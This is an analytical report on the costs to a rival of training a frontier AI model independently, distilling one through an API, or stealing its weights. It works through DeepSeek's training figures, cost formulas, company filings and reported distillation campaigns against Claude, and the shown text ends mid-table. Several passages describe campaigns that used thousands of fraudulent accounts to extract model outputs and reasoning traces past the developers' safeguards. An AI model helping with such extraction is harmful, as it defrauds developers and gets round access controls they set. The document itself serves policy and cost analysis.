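# What it costs a rival to distil, steal or independently train a frontier AI model

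## Three ways for a rival to obtain a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. A handful of companies make them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and they mostly sell access to their models without handing over the models themselves. A rival company or state that wants a model as good has three options. It can train one from scratch, train one on the leading model's answers to a large number of questions (distillation), or steal the file that contains the leading model. These routes differ in cost and in what the rival ends up with. Understanding the second difference requires knowing how a model is made.

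### How developers make a model

The developer first trains a neural network to predict the next token, a unit of about three quarters of an English word, in an enormous body of text that includes much of the public internet. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the errors. The Chinese company DeepSeek has described this process in unusual detail. Its V3 network has 671 billion weights, and according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by Guo, Yang and colleagues, the company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. This stage produces a base model, which has learned a great deal but which nobody has yet refined for particular tasks.

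The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good worked answers. For R1, the reasoning model built on V3, DeepSeek collected about 800,000 examples averaging 5,355 tokens each. They total about 4.3 billion tokens, less than a three-thousandth of the text used to train the base model. A rival could plausibly buy a set this small as outputs from another company's model, which explains much of the interest in distillation.

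In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems and software rewards it for success. DeepSeek drew 16 attempts at each question, scored them, and calculated each attempt's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are right. The mean is then 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes outputs like the right attempts more likely and outputs like the wrong ones less likely. An early version, R1-Zero, went through this stage without prior fine-tuning, and its score on a US school mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

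Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who builds open models, stresses in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that generating attempts takes most of the computing in reinforcement learning, and that these attempts must come from the model being trained. A rival can buy another model's answers for fine-tuning, but it must generate the attempts on its own chips.

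### What an API returns, and why distillation changed its meaning

A finished model is a file of weights, which Helen Toner of Georgetown University puts at several terabytes for a leading model (Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). Anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model and alter it, so developers keep the file on guarded servers and sell access through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send text to the model and get text back. The customer does not see the weights. Developers usually also hide the full chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the leading labs' industry body. Lambert thinks fear of distillation is the likely reason Google stopped showing Gemini's chain of thought.

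An API of this kind also withholds the probabilities that the original form of distillation needed. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) sought to compress a large, slow model into a small, fast one. They trained the small model on the probability that the large one gave to every possible answer, whereas ordinary training uses only the correct answer. In an example from Quanta Magazine's *How Distillation Makes AI Models Smaller and Cheaper*, the large model gives a picture a 30% chance of being a dog, 20% a cat, 5% a cow and 0.5% a car. The small model can learn from those figures that dogs look rather like cats and hardly at all like cars, which it could not learn from the label "dog" alone.

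A confident teacher model puts nearly all its probability on one answer, so Hinton and his co-authors flattened the distribution before training the student on it. A network computes a raw score z for each answer and converts the scores into probabilities with the formula q_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T), where T, the temperature, is normally 1. If there are two answers and their raw scores differ by 4, their probabilities are 98% and 2% when T is 1, and 73% and 27% when T is 4. The student trains on the flattened probabilities and returns to a temperature of 1 after training. On a standard test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. The smaller network made only 74 when it was also trained on the large network's probabilities. When the researchers removed every 3 from the student's training examples and then corrected a single setting, the student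 still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, because it had learned their shape from the probabilities attached to other digits.

A customer who gets only text cannot train a model on the full set of probabilities behind each answer. Developers today instead collect answers from a stronger model and train their own to predict them, which Lambert would call using synthetic data. Each answer carries less information than the probabilities behind it, so an outsider would probably need more answers than the model's owner would.

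### What each route delivers

A rival that trains independently pays for every stage above, including the experiments that precede the final run and often fail. It ends up with weights it owns outright and people who know how they made them. Toner groups this knowledge under "algorithmic secrets", which include the model's design, the order of the training steps, and practical details that may fit into one sentence. The knowledge carries over to the next model, so part of what a rival spends on its first model is an investment in its second.

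Distillation gives a rival training data, but the rival still needs a model to train. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, lists four uses for a stronger model's output: supplying new training examples, supplying written-out reasoning, cleaning a developer's existing data, and grading the student model's attempts during reinforcement learning. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes how a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University improved Qwen2.5-72B, a model that Alibaba had already paid to train. The team selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had a cheaper OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples for the training.

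Training on a teacher's answers can give a student model abilities that reinforcement learning alone would not. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compares versions of one small mathematics model by the share of problems each solves at least once in a given number of tries. The version trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers did better than the base model however many tries both had. Reinforcement learning alone mostly made the base model more reliable at problems it could already solve with enough tries. However, the student was small, and its teacher was an open model whose reasoning anyone can read in full. A rival distilling a closed frontier model has poorer data to train on and a student already closer to its teacher in ability. DeepSeek's researchers, who made the distilled model, judged distillation economical but thought that going beyond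 the frontier would still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

A rival that steals the weights gets an exact copy of the model without needing the original team, the months of research or the money for training, and can build on it, as Toner notes. It can also read all the probabilities that an API hides, so it can use the 2015 form of distillation as well. However, it still needs chips to run the model. A file of several terabytes fills the memory of many advanced processors, and a service with millions of users needs many copies running at once. The thief also does not learn from the file how the model was made, and when the leader releases a better model a few months later, the thief has to steal again or fall behind. The difficulty of the first theft depends on the thief, and the research organisation RAND sorts attackers into five classes by their people, time,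 budget and state support.

Thieves also take know-how, as in two cases Toner recounts. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messages and took information about how the company develops its technology, and in January 2026 a US court convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google employee, of taking confidential files, many of them about the company's AI chips. Such material makes independent training cheaper for whoever receives it but does not by itself produce a working model, so an estimate should count it under independent training.

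### From DeepSeek-R1 to the official warnings

These distinctions became a policy issue in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. A little-known company appeared to have matched the best American models for a fraction of the money, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost more stock-market value in one day than any company ever had. Allegations that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's o1 followed almost immediately. Guo and colleagues write that the base model was trained on text from web pages and e-books, and that some of those pages contained answers by OpenAI's models, but that DeepSeek did not include such answers on purpose.

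In February 2026 OpenAI told a US House committee that it saw signs that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models (Defense One, 2026). The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of drawing more than 16 million exchanges from its Claude models through fraudulent accounts. In an April memorandum, the White House named no companies and conceded that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original", as quoted by Asia Times. But in September, NSA, CISA and FBI's joint advisory on *Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) named six firms and described distillation as the core of their development strategy.

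The agencies' case is weaker for R1 than for later models. They say DeepSeek trained R1 and V3 by distilling systems that include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but those two came out months after R1's first release and could have contributed only to later versions. Toner doubts that distillation is the main reason Chinese developers keep up, and Lambert does not consider it crucial. But it evidently matters to some of them. Z.AI, one of the six firms, planned to release its next flagship model in November 2026 but did not. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation and expected new limits on computing power to lengthen it.

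### Whether distillation is theft

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in April that the campaigns were meant "to steal American AI", according to MeriTalk. A bill in Congress is titled the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. At a meeting with US officials in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, but said they were open to acting against conduct that did amount to intellectual property theft.

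In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) makes the fullest legal argument against calling distillation theft. Copyright does not fit, because a distiller never copies the model's code and US law does not treat an AI system as an author. Patents do not fit either, since a distiller need not use any patented method. Trade secret law protects what a company takes reasonable steps to keep secret, but anybody with an account can obtain ordinary answers. Distilling a competitor's model usually breaks the competitor's terms of service, but so do many things that nobody would call theft. Sokhansanj sees firmer legal ground in how distillers gain access, since using false identities or trying to evade a ban may violate the US law against computer fraud. He also notes that distillation is common. Elon Musk, testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI, acknowledged that his company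 xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some degree, and said that AI companies generally distil one another's models. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert raises a related worry that talk of "distillation attacks" will discredit a method that universities and small developers depend on.

The trade secret argument is the most open to challenge. Sokhansanj grants that the case would look different if distillers obtained hidden reasoning, but he finds no evidence that they do. Anthropic reports that Moonshot tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces, and the security agencies list the extraction of reasoning among the firms' tactics. Neither account establishes how much of the real hidden text anyone obtained, rather than a plausible reconstruction that the model wrote on request. Toner also suggests that a distiller that recreated a competitor's training data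 might be acquiring a trade secret by improper means.

For someone estimating costs, what the rival obtains matters more than the legal label. A thief obtains the model, while a distiller obtains text and still has to train a model on it. "Theft" is therefore the right word for taking weights. A distiller's legal exposure belongs in the estimate as a separate item, mainly to cover the cost of any fraud it may commit to get access.

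### Fixing the target and the starting point

A cost estimate needs to specify what the rival is trying to obtain. Only theft can provide an exact copy, however much the rival spends on querying the model or buying chips. All three routes are open to a rival seeking parity on broad tests, but the choice of tests can determine whether its model counts as level or well behind. CNAS observes that Chinese models come close to American ones on programming and science benchmarks but lag on tests of abstract reasoning. Obtaining a single skill costs much less. The campaigns that Anthropic described targeted coding, the use of software tools and step-by-step reasoning, all of which Claude did unusually well. A developer that already has a decent model may want only those skills.

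The cost of a route also depends on what the rival already has. The full cost of a programme covers everything, including chips, staff, data, failed experiments and the final training run. The extra cost of a route is the difference between the programme's full cost with that route and without it. Suppose a firm spends $500 million on its own model and another $10 million on querying a competitor's. The full cost is $510 million, and the extra cost of distilling is $10 million. If the competitor's answers save the firm $30 million that it would otherwise have paid people to write examples, the full cost falls to $480 million and the extra cost of distilling is minus $20 million.

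Public debate often confuses the extra cost of distillation with the full cost of obtaining a model. Anthropic writes that distillation gives competitors powerful capabilities at a fraction of the cost of independent development. That can be true of the extra cost to a laboratory that already has a strong base model, but it is badly wrong about the full cost to a newcomer. Researchers at Berkeley trained Sky-T1, a reasoning model, for less than $450, but that sum paid only for additional training of an existing model. According to the agencies, DeepSeek's much-quoted $5.6 million leaves out the cost of the data they accuse the company of distilling.

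The extra cost is also hard to observe from outside. CNAS explains that to measure what distillation adds, an analyst would need the developer's private data and would have to train the same model with and without the distilled data, in runs that cost hundreds of millions of dollars at the frontier. Analysts instead have to infer the saving from the volume of questions and the cost of getting similar data in other ways.

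### Three buyers

Three kinds of rival differ most in what they start with. A start-up has little money, few chips and no base model of its own, though it can download an open one. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026) models a small firm in roughly this position that distils a larger competitor's model and uses what it saves on procuring data to undercut the competitor's price. Such a firm needs a product it can sell, and a model that does one thing well may be enough.

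A large technology firm, such as Alibaba, already has data centres, engineers and a line of models. Its full costs are high whatever it does, so it chooses between the routes by the extra cost of each. It also has foreign customers, suppliers and investors, so it has a lot to lose if it gets caught.

A state can afford any of the three routes. It has intelligence services, it can wait, and foreign courts can do little to it. It may not want to sell anything, and a single copy that its military or security services can run on their own chips might be all it needs. An exact copy is therefore worth more to a state than to a company, which could never openly sell stolen weights.

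Real cases do not always fit under one heading. The US agencies believe the six Chinese firms probably acted with their government's awareness. The Chinese government documents that Reuters reviewed encourage distillation in general but do not tell companies to distil American models. A state that merely tolerates distillation by its companies may get much of the benefit while the companies pay for the queries.

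## Estimating the cost of training an equivalent model independently

Most estimates of the cost of independent training start with the final training run, the computation that produces the released model, because outsiders can estimate its cost from a few numbers. But that run is a small part of what a developer spends. A full estimate also has to include earlier experiments, staff and data, and then subtract what a rival saves by building its model after another developer has built one.

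### Pricing a training run

Denain and Wu (2026) write for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the money and computing that go into AI. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, they calculate the cost of a training run with the following formula.

cost = operations ÷ (peak chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

An operation is a single addition or multiplication. Training takes roughly six operations per token for every weight that is active in processing that token: two to make the prediction and four to work out how the weight should change. Peak chip speed is the most operations a chip can do per second. Denain and Wu use 9.89 × 10^14, or nearly a quadrillion, for Nvidia's H800, the chip DeepSeek used. Chips can't sustain their peak speed because they spend much of their time waiting for data from their memory or from other chips. Utilisation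 is the fraction of the peak achieved in practice. The 3,600 converts seconds into hours.

Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 15% to 35% for pre-training and supervised fine-tuning. They assume less for reinforcement learning, because generating attempts uses the chips less efficiently. They give 5% to 20% for that stage in their main text but 1% to 10% in their appendix, so this input is especially uncertain. They assume an H800 costs $1.50 to $3.00 an hour.

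A rental price already includes the servers, the network and the electricity. Electricity is a small share of the cost, so a state that gives its developers free power saves them little. For leading models up to GPT-4 and Gemini, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman et al., 2024) puts energy at 2% to 6% of the cost, the network that links the chips at 9% to 13%, and other server components at 15% to 22%.

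### DeepSeek-V3 and its $5.6 million

DeepSeek-V3 is a good model to practise on because DeepSeek published nearly all the inputs. Its mixture-of-experts design uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token. At six operations per weight per token, training those 37 billion weights on 14.8 trillion tokens takes 3.3 × 10^24 operations. At 35% utilisation, the formula gives 2.6 million chip-hours.

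DeepSeek's own count is very close. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2.664 million H800 GPU hours for pre-training, 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 for post-training, or 2.788 million in all. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the total cost is $5.576 million.

*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) independently estimates the size of DeepSeek's training run from the model's design and a rule of thumb that a network should be trained on about 20 tokens per weight. It arrives at 2.9 × 10^24 operations and about 2.5 million chip-hours, a tenth below DeepSeek's count. The dollar estimates differ much more, at $2.9 million compared with DeepSeek's $5.6 million, but nearly all of that gap comes from the paper's lower price of about $1.16 per chip-hour. Analysts comparing training costs should therefore compare chip-hours first.

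So the figure is a credible estimate of what it would cost to rent the chips for one successful run. DeepSeek's report states that the figure excludes earlier research and ablation experiments, which are trial runs in which researchers change or remove one part of a system to see whether it matters. The figure also assumes that somebody will rent out 2,048 chips for two months. A newcomer that had to buy them at, say, $30,000 each would pay $61 million, not including servers.

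The NSA, CISA and FBI call the $5.6 million figure misleading for another reason, which is that it omits the cost of distilled data. This criticism is hard to apply to the original V3. DeepSeek published the figure in December 2024, when only a few of the twelve teacher models on the agencies' list existed, all in the GPT-4 family. Post-training, which would have used most of any distilled answers, also accounts for only about $10,000 of the figure.

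But the agencies are right that the cost of DeepSeek's run may not be the cost of training V3 independently. If DeepSeek used a teacher's answers, a developer without a teacher would have had to produce that data some other way, which could easily cost more than the run. If a developer paid people $50 per example to write 800,000 worked examples, the number DeepSeek later used to fine-tune R1, the data would cost $40 million, or seven times the cost of the computing.

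### A run at the frontier

Leading developers no longer publish how much compute they use for training runs, so an analyst has to assume a figure. A reasonable illustration is 5 × 10^26 operations, about 150 times the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. On H800s at 30% utilisation, this run would take 468 million chip-hours and cost about $0.9 billion at $2 per chip-hour.

Newer chips change the cost less than their extra speed alone would, because they also rent for more. Nvidia's B200 does about 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second at the same numerical precision, 2.3 times as many as the H800. The run is cheaper on B200s only if each rents for less than about $4.55 an hour. The table assumes B200 prices both above and below that figure.

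| Chip | Utilisation | Price per chip-hour | Chip-hours | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H800 | 30% | $2.00 | 468 million | $0.94 billion |
| H800 | 35% | $1.50 | 401 million | $0.60 billion |
| H800 | 15% | $3.00 | 936 million | $2.8 billion |
| B200 | 30% | $4.00 | 206 million | $0.82 billion |
| B200 | 30% | $6.00 | 206 million | $1.2 billion |

On the same chip, the estimated training cost varies almost fivefold across Epoch's ranges for utilisation and price. A single figure for a frontier run is therefore not very useful without its assumptions.

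Reinforcement learning raises the estimate. If a tenth of the operations in the first row ran at 5% utilisation instead of 30%, that tenth would cost six times as much, and the whole run would cost $1.4 billion. Developers have been spending more on this stage. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists the disclosed costs of several models, including M1, a 2025 reasoning model by MiniMax. M1's reinforcement learning took three weeks on 512 H800s, or 258,048 chip-hours. It cost only about $0.53 million, but that is about fifty times what DeepSeek spent on all of V3's post-training.

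The same guide shows how much a model's design affects the cost of training it. Apertus, a Swiss public model with 70 billion weights, was trained on about as many tokens as V3 but took roughly 6 million chip-hours on the newer H200. Unlike V3, Apertus uses all its weights for every token, so training it took nearly twice as many operations even though it has only about a tenth as many weights.

A rival also needs enough chips in one place. To finish the illustrative run in 90 days, it would need about 217,000 H800s or 95,000 B200s working together, whereas DeepSeek needed 2,048 H800s. It may not get them at the prices in the table. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's stock-market filing as saying that computing bought under short-term commitments "currently costs significantly more" than under its multi-year deals. Anthropic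 normally books capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it, according to *Anthropic's quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026). A rival that starts at once will pay the higher price, and one that books that far ahead will start a year or more later, by which time the leader will have released a better model.

### How much of the computing goes into final runs

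Before a final training run, a developer tests ideas at small scale, generates synthetic data and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu use "R&D compute" to mean the compute spent on all of this and on the final runs, and they tried to measure the final runs' share.

For OpenAI, Denain and Wu used an earlier Epoch estimate that the company spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which roughly $500 million went into final training runs for released models such as GPT-4.5. MiniMax and Z.AI had to disclose their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu used the formula above to estimate the cost of each model the two companies had released, then compared the total with the disclosed spending.

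A company pays for a model months before releasing it, so Denain and Wu compared each company's spending over a year with the models it released in the 12 months starting one quarter later. They compared the $141 million MiniMax spent from October 2024 to September 2025 with its 2025 releases, and the $216 million Z.AI spent in the year to June 2025 with its releases from October 2024 to September 2025.

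Final training runs took 9.6% of R&D compute at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.AI and 22.6% at MiniMax. So for every dollar spent on a final run, OpenAI spent about $10.40 on R&D compute in total, Z.AI about $8.10 and MiniMax about $4.40.

These shares are rough. Denain and Wu ran the calculation 50,000 times with different values for utilisation, price and any undisclosed model sizes, and describe the resulting error bars as wide. MiniMax's video generator Hailuo 02, for example, could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. That figure is somewhat too low, because it excludes the cost of training Hailuo but includes the cost of the research behind it. Z.AI's share is probably too high, because its disclosed spending covers only computing it bought from others, not its own machines.

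It is also unclear what period the MiniMax figure covers. In a separate breakdown, Epoch AI attributes $142 million of R&D compute to MiniMax for the first nine months of 2025, almost exactly what Denain and Wu attribute to twelve months. If the money covers only nine months, MiniMax spent more over the full year and its share is below 22.6%. The same breakdown gives Z.AI $183 million for the first half of 2025, which leaves only $33 million for the previous six months. When spending rises that fast, shifting the period by three months can change the ratio a great deal.

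The main finding probably holds despite these caveats, since the central estimates put final runs below a quarter of R&D compute spending at all three companies. MiniMax is the least certain case. If Hailuo 02 cost the full $51 million, that model alone accounted for 36% of the company's R&D compute spending. Denain and Wu note that they measured spending, not computing operations. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending.

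Applying these ratios to the cost of a final training run gives an estimate of total R&D compute spending. For V3's $5.6 million run, the estimate is $25 million to $58 million. For the illustrative $0.94 billion frontier run, it is $4.1 billion using MiniMax's ratio, $7.6 billion using Z.AI's and $9.8 billion using OpenAI's. The ratios come from companies that released several models in a year, so the frontier estimates describe a year's work in which all the final runs together cost $0.94 billion. A rival that wanted only one model might spend less.

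### Failed runs, staff and data

An estimate built up from a single run needs to add failed and repeated runs, but one that applies these ratios already includes them in R&D compute. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on an open model, gives examples. For supervised fine-tuning, the team tried four learning rates, the setting that controls how far each batch of examples shifts the weights. Each trial used 256 chips for 36 hours, so the four took 36,864 chip-hours, while counting only one would have given 9,216. The team then needed another 12 hours to evaluate and combine the results. A later stage should have taken about 18 hours but took several days because the cluster was unstable. The team published elapsed time instead of a single dollar figure, partly because counts of pre-training hours leave out this kind of work.

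Staff are the next large cost. Epoch AI based its breakdown on stock-exchange filings for the two Chinese companies and on press reports of near-final projections for Anthropic. It could not separate Anthropic's staff costs from the company's other costs.

| Millions of dollars | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, Jan–Sept 2025 | Z.AI, Jan–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
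| Computing to serve customers | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900 (with other costs) | 48 | 72 |
| Other | included above | 86 | 48 |
| Total | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |

At the Chinese companies, staff cost 34% and 39% as much as R&D compute. At Anthropic, staff and everything else together cost 71% as much. Some staff sell the product or run the offices, so these percentages overstate the cost of developers. Adding costs in these proportions to the earlier range puts the total cost of the programme for the illustrative frontier run at about $5.5 billion to $17 billion.

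The cost depends somewhat on where the rival hires. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. But if wages cost a third as much as computing, halving them reduces the combined cost by only about an eighth.

Data is the hardest item to price, and the filings do not list it separately. Part of its cost is already included in R&D compute, since developers generate much of their training data with their own models. Payments to people who write or check examples, and licences for text, fall under other costs, along with marketing and rent. An analyst without inside information can at least price the data directly, as in the $50 example above, and then check that the result does not exceed the entire "other" line of a comparable company.

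### What the newest filings add

The best recent evidence on a frontier developer's spending comes from Anthropic's preparations for a stock-market listing. Its first public filing, in October 2026, showed compute and infrastructure expense of $8.945 billion for the first half of the year, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Most of this went to R&D and less than a third to serving customers (Downing, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026). Anthropic therefore spent at least $4.5 billion, and perhaps about $6 billion, on R&D compute in six months, compared with $4.1 billion in the whole of 2025.

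At that pace, R&D compute would cost $9 billion to $12 billion a year. If final runs account for a tenth to a quarter of that, Anthropic spends very roughly $1 billion to $3 billion a year on them. The illustrative run's cost of $0.94 billion is therefore plausible for a single frontier model, though it may be low. Cottier and colleagues projected in 2024 that the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027, which now looks about right.

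Spending has since accelerated. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the previous two quarters combined, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Some of the jump reflects higher prices rather than additional computing, since Deutscher reports a $5 billion charge for hardware that the company had to buy at a premium.

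You estimates that OpenAI's compute spending triples each year. If R&D has kept its share of that spending, the $5 billion spent on it in 2024 would have grown to about $45 billion by 2026, though this is only an extrapolation. At the growth rates You reports, figures from two years earlier understate a leading developer's spending by a factor of nine to sixteen.

To keep up year after year, a rival also has to raise the money. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 17, offers about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each. The sale would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees, enough for about a year and a half of computing at the company's third-quarter rate of spending. Few companies could raise that much, and spending it would strain the budgets of most states.

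The Chinese filings show that a close follower spends far less. Excluding the cost of serving customers, MiniMax spends about $370 million a year and Z.AI about $610 million, if the periods they disclosed are typical. Their models are useful and widely used, though behind the best American ones. For a rival content with that position, these totals are a better guide to cost than any multiple of the cost of a frontier training run. But they are not a clean measure of the cost of independent training, because the US agencies accuse both companies of distilling American models.

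In September 2026, Anthropic proposed that frontier developers publish how they allocate their computing, and gave a snapshot of its own allocation in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures. If other companies published theirs too, analysts could use a measured split for each company instead of ratios borrowed from three.

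### The follower's discount

A company that trains a model after somebody else has done so can expect to pay less. It learns from papers, rumours and new employees which ideas worked, and can skip many of the experiments that failed. Sometimes it only needs to know that something is possible. Training costs also fall because each generation of chips does more work for the money and better methods get the same result from fewer operations. RAND has modelled this decline.

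Epoch AI gives the example of a small group of academics who came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. Similarly, several other laboratories had their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI releasing the first, o1. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with 4 × 10^24 operations, and guesses that o1 took ten times as many. A follower can also reduce the number of operations by copying V3's design, which DeepSeek has published. A network that used all 671 billion weights for every token would have needed 18 times as many operations, although it would probably have been a better model.

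Suppose the leader spent $10 billion on R&D compute, with $1 billion on the final run and $9 billion on the work before it. A follower that can skip half of the earlier work spends $5.5 billion. If cheaper chips and better methods also halve the cost of the remaining work, it spends $2.75 billion. A follower that knew exactly what to do and needed no experiments would save 90% even without cheaper chips or better methods. Denain and Wu write that a competitor who learns what works could replicate the results for a fraction of the original cost.

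The ratios from MiniMax and Z.AI offer a partial test of whether followers skip experiments. If they do, final runs should take a larger share of their R&D compute than of the leader's. In the example, the share rises from 10% to 18% when the follower skips half of the earlier work. The test cannot detect savings from cheaper chips or better methods, which reduce the cost of experiments and final runs alike and so leave the share unchanged.

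MiniMax seems to have avoided nearly two-thirds of the exploration that OpenAI did. Final runs made up 22.6% of its R&D compute spending, so it spent $3.40 on other R&D compute for each dollar of final runs, compared with $9.40 for OpenAI. Z.AI spent $7.10 and so avoided only about a quarter. For a final run of the same cost, total R&D compute spending would be 58% lower than OpenAI's for MiniMax and 22% lower for Z.AI.

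That disagreement may not mean much. Without its video models, MiniMax's final runs have almost the same share as Z.AI's, and the interval around that share allows for anything from more exploration than OpenAI's to about a third as much. The accounting problems described above also tend to exaggerate the discount, since counting Z.AI's own machines and using a longer spending period for MiniMax would both lower the final runs' share. The evidence is consistent with a discount of a half or no discount at all, and Denain and Wu conclude that three data points are inconclusive.

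Even a firm result for MiniMax would not show how much an independent follower saves. Denain and Wu point out that MiniMax's high share is consistent with Anthropic's report that MiniMax drew over 13 million exchanges from Claude, more than DeepSeek or Moonshot. A company that gets its training data from a competitor's model needs to run fewer experiments of its own. An analyst who credits any computing saved by distillation to independent training will underestimate what independent training costs.

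Epoch AI doubts that learning from others can make up for having a tenth of the leader's computing power. MiniMax and Z.AI still spend far more on experiments than on final training runs, so learning from the frontier has not removed their need to experiment. Leading laboratories also learn from their followers by reading their papers and studying their open models. And even if a follower understood a new method on the day of its release, it would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leader continued to advance. These points matter most for a rival that wants to catch up with the leader. A rival that only wants to match a model already on the market does not need to keep pace with the leader and can wait for prices to fall.

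The $4.1 billion estimate for R&D compute uses MiniMax's ratio, so it already assumes that the rival skips most of the leader's experiments. Halving it for the same reason would count that saving twice. The $9.8 billion estimate uses OpenAI's ratio and assumes no such saving. Either estimate can be reduced if the cost of computing falls. If waiting a year halved that cost, the range would drop to about $2 billion to $5 billion, and the rival would have a model equal to the previous year's best.

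## Estimating what a distillation campaign pays for queries

A company that distils a competitor's model has to pay for the answers it trains on. An outsider can estimate that bill by multiplying three numbers.

cost = exchanges × tokens per exchange × price per token

An exchange is one request to a model and its reply. Developers that detect a campaign sometimes publish how many exchanges they counted, and their prices are public. They do not usually publish how many tokens those exchanges contained, so an analyst has to assume that number. The resulting estimate covers only the cost of the text, not the cost of training a model on it.

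### The February campaigns

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that about 24,000 fraudulent accounts had been used to distil its models. It attributed 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects, assumed that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, or about 150 billion to 400 billion tokens in all. Anthropic's list price for output from Claude Opus 4.6, its top model at the time, was $25 per million tokens. At that price, the three campaigns would have cost about $4 million to $10 million.

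*So you want to steal a model?*, by the blogger zeetwii, estimates that the same campaigns cost $3.2 million. The difference comes entirely from the number of tokens. zeetwii assumed 8,000 per exchange, the top of a range for ordinary conversations, and thought that was probably too high. It may be too low for these campaigns, because MiniMax and Moonshot were targeting coding and the use of software tools, and a coding program sends the model long files along with a record of everything it has done so far.

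Lambert's range may also be too high. The worked examples that DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1 averaged 5,355 tokens, so a distiller collecting single answers might need no more than that per answer. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI write of "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges". Taken literally, that suggests about a thousand tokens per exchange, which would cut the February bill to about $0.4 million. The agencies probably meant the phrase loosely, but no public source settles the question.

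A distiller that knows exactly what it wants can spend much less than any of these totals. Buying as many tokens as R1's fine-tuning set contained would cost about $107,000 at $25 per million. Paying people to write the same number of examples would cost $40 million at $50 each. The February campaigns were far larger than R1's set, partly because the companies also used Claude for other work. DeepSeek, for example, had it grade answers for reinforcement learning.

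### Larger counts from June and September

In June, Anthropic wrote to US lawmakers accusing operators affiliated with Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign it had seen. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, through more than 25,000 accounts. *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) puts the number of accounts at almost 25,000, a difference too small to matter. On Lambert's assumption of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Alibaba would have received 288 billion to 720 billion tokens, worth $7.2 million to $18 million at $25 per million.

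The numbers were much higher three months later, when Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July and gave new counts for four other companies. The table applies Lambert's range and the $25 price to all of Anthropic's figures.

| Company | Period | Exchanges | Tokens | Bill at $25 per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
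| DeepSeek | Disclosed February 2026 | 150,000 | 1.5–3.8 billion | $0.04–0.09 million |
| Moonshot | Disclosed February 2026 | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion | $0.9–2.1 million |
| MiniMax | Disclosed February 2026 | 13 million | 130–325 billion | $3.3–8.1 million |
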